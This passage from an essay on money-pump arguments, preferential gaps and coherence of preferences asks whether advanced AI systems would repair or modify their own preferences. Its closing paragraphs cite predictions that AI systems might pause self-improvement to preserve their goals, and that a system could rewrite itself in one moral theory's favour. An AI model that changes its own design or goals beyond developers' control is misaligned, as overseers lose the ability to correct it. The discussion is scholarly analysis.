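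In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access, when the original $5 membership allowed use all day. An observer could invent tastes that would justify this, but if the assistant just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change its policy. Grace thinks the natural way to do so is to change the preferences that produce the policy.

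The assistant could instead adopt the comparison rule and refuse the discount because it has already given up a better deal. The user would then keep the $7 membership, but the assistant would still prefer the discounted one, so some of the conflict would remain. The same happens to the scholar when she refuses a contract she wants. A patch on cyclic preferences reduces the losses and therefore the pressure, but the remaining conflict may push the agent to drop the patch as much as to revise its preferences. If it drops the patch, the losses return, so in such cases the patch may only have delayed the repair.

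With preferential gaps, by contrast, the comparison rule relieves the pressure toward self-repair that comes from repeated losses. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls, and she expects it to end up valuing a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones. What she calls indifference is a preferential gap, because changing the price from 11 to 14 doesn't settle the choice. Without a rule, the creature might repeatedly buy a red ball for 14 blue ones and sell it for 11, losing three each time. Under the comparison rule, it can't accept 11 after giving up 14, so the losses stop after the first purchase and no longer push it toward 12. The creature never has to act against a preference to follow the rule. Competitors that don't have to remember old offers could still put some pressure on it.

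Grace says that nobody knows how strong the force is. She points out that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but also that computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. Bales cites evidence that many other animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. In a footnote, Grace also doubts whether a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. She sets the question aside, but it matters for the scholar, who can't work out from her preferences which of her three rankings to reverse.

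### A verdict on rationality and a forecast of behaviour

Gustafsson would call the patched scholar irrational because he objects to the structure of her preferences, not to what she does in the dean's office. Even if he is right, Omohundro's forecast could be wrong, since it depends on which situations arise and what the agent does in them. Similarly, many theorists think it is irrational to violate Independence, but predictions that assume people never violate it would often be wrong.

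In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy argues that preferences can be irrational even when no one can exploit them. He considers a man with the scholar's preferences who is in no danger of manipulation and so needs no precautions. Levy still thinks him irrational, because whatever he chooses, he will prefer something else. No patch answers this criticism, but the man isn't losing money either, so Omohundro's argument gives him no reason to change. He might repair his preferences because he hated being dissatisfied, but that would be a different prediction, based on a different motive. An agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles doesn't have this problem, because it can always choose an option without preferring another.

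Rabinowicz suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, which applies to each choice rather than to the series as a whole. On this view, an agent could choose rationally every time and still lose money that a more resolute agent would keep. If developers or competitors reward agents for what they end up with, the resolute agent would do better.

The disagreement also affects how agents may use their memories. Gustafsson's principle about lost options, Decision-Tree Separability, lets an agent remember those options as long as they don't affect which of its remaining options are rational. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore overstates its objection when it says the principle leaves agents without a memory. But the principle is implausible as a prediction of how agents will behave, since it is easy to program a system to consult a list of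 past offers.

Thornley relies on this difference between rationality and behaviour when he argues that money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences in advanced AI systems. Bales agrees that an argument about rationality may fail as a prediction, but he suspects that the money-pump argument for Completeness succeeds for his own purpose, which is to model how AI systems behave. He takes Thornley to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales doesn't develop the point, but his definition of preference may support it. He defines a preference by how an agent is disposed to choose, so if an agent's history settled most of its choices across gaps in its preferences, a modeller would see few signs of those gaps.

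Thornley's question matters more for predicting self-repair. An agent can behave for a while as though it had complete preferences without having changed any of them, and only a change in its preferences would confirm Omohundro's prediction.

### Whether to expect self-modification

Bales also finds it unclear whether AI systems would modify themselves to avoid exploitation. The early argument was that they would have an incentive to do so, and that it would be easier for them than for humans because they are made of code. He bases his own version on the pressure that developers, competition and other AI systems exert on a system's design.

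Salib gives a reason for caution about self-improvement that also applies to changing one's own preferences. He distinguishes the abilities to improve oneself, to see that the improved system may not share one's goals, and to ensure that it shares them. A system with only the first two abilities has reason to wait, and he predicts that AI systems of roughly human ability would prefer to pause improvements until they had the third. An agent in this position could use a choice rule to block exploitation in the meantime.

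If developers make the changes instead, the result depends on what they train for. In 2019, Wei Dai described several ways in which Yudkowsky's claim could fail:

- Training can't cover every situation, so an agent may behave inconsistently in unfamiliar ones. Dai notes that sufficiently broad training might produce an explicit utility maximizer, which would remain one in new situations. Patches learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations too.
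- Developers may want a system that uses little computing power, and leaving an inconsistency in place is often cheaper than removing it. Dai expects this protection to weaken as computing gets cheaper, because developers who use more of it will build more competitive systems. Cheaper computing would also make it easier to remember and compare old offers.
- Developers may want the system to stay inconsistent. Dai cites Peter Eckersley's proposal that an AI system which is uncertain about morality should pick a moral theory at random for each decision.

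A system built to Eckersley's design could pay for a swap under one theory and pay to reverse it under another. The comparison rule could stop the second payment if money was worth keeping under both theories. But Dai points out that during one theory's turn, the system might rewrite itself entirely in that theory's favour, or that several theories might merge into a single consistent agent. The comparison rule wouldn't prevent either. Requiring changes to the system's design to be acceptable under every theory would block the takeover, but not a merger that met the same requirement.
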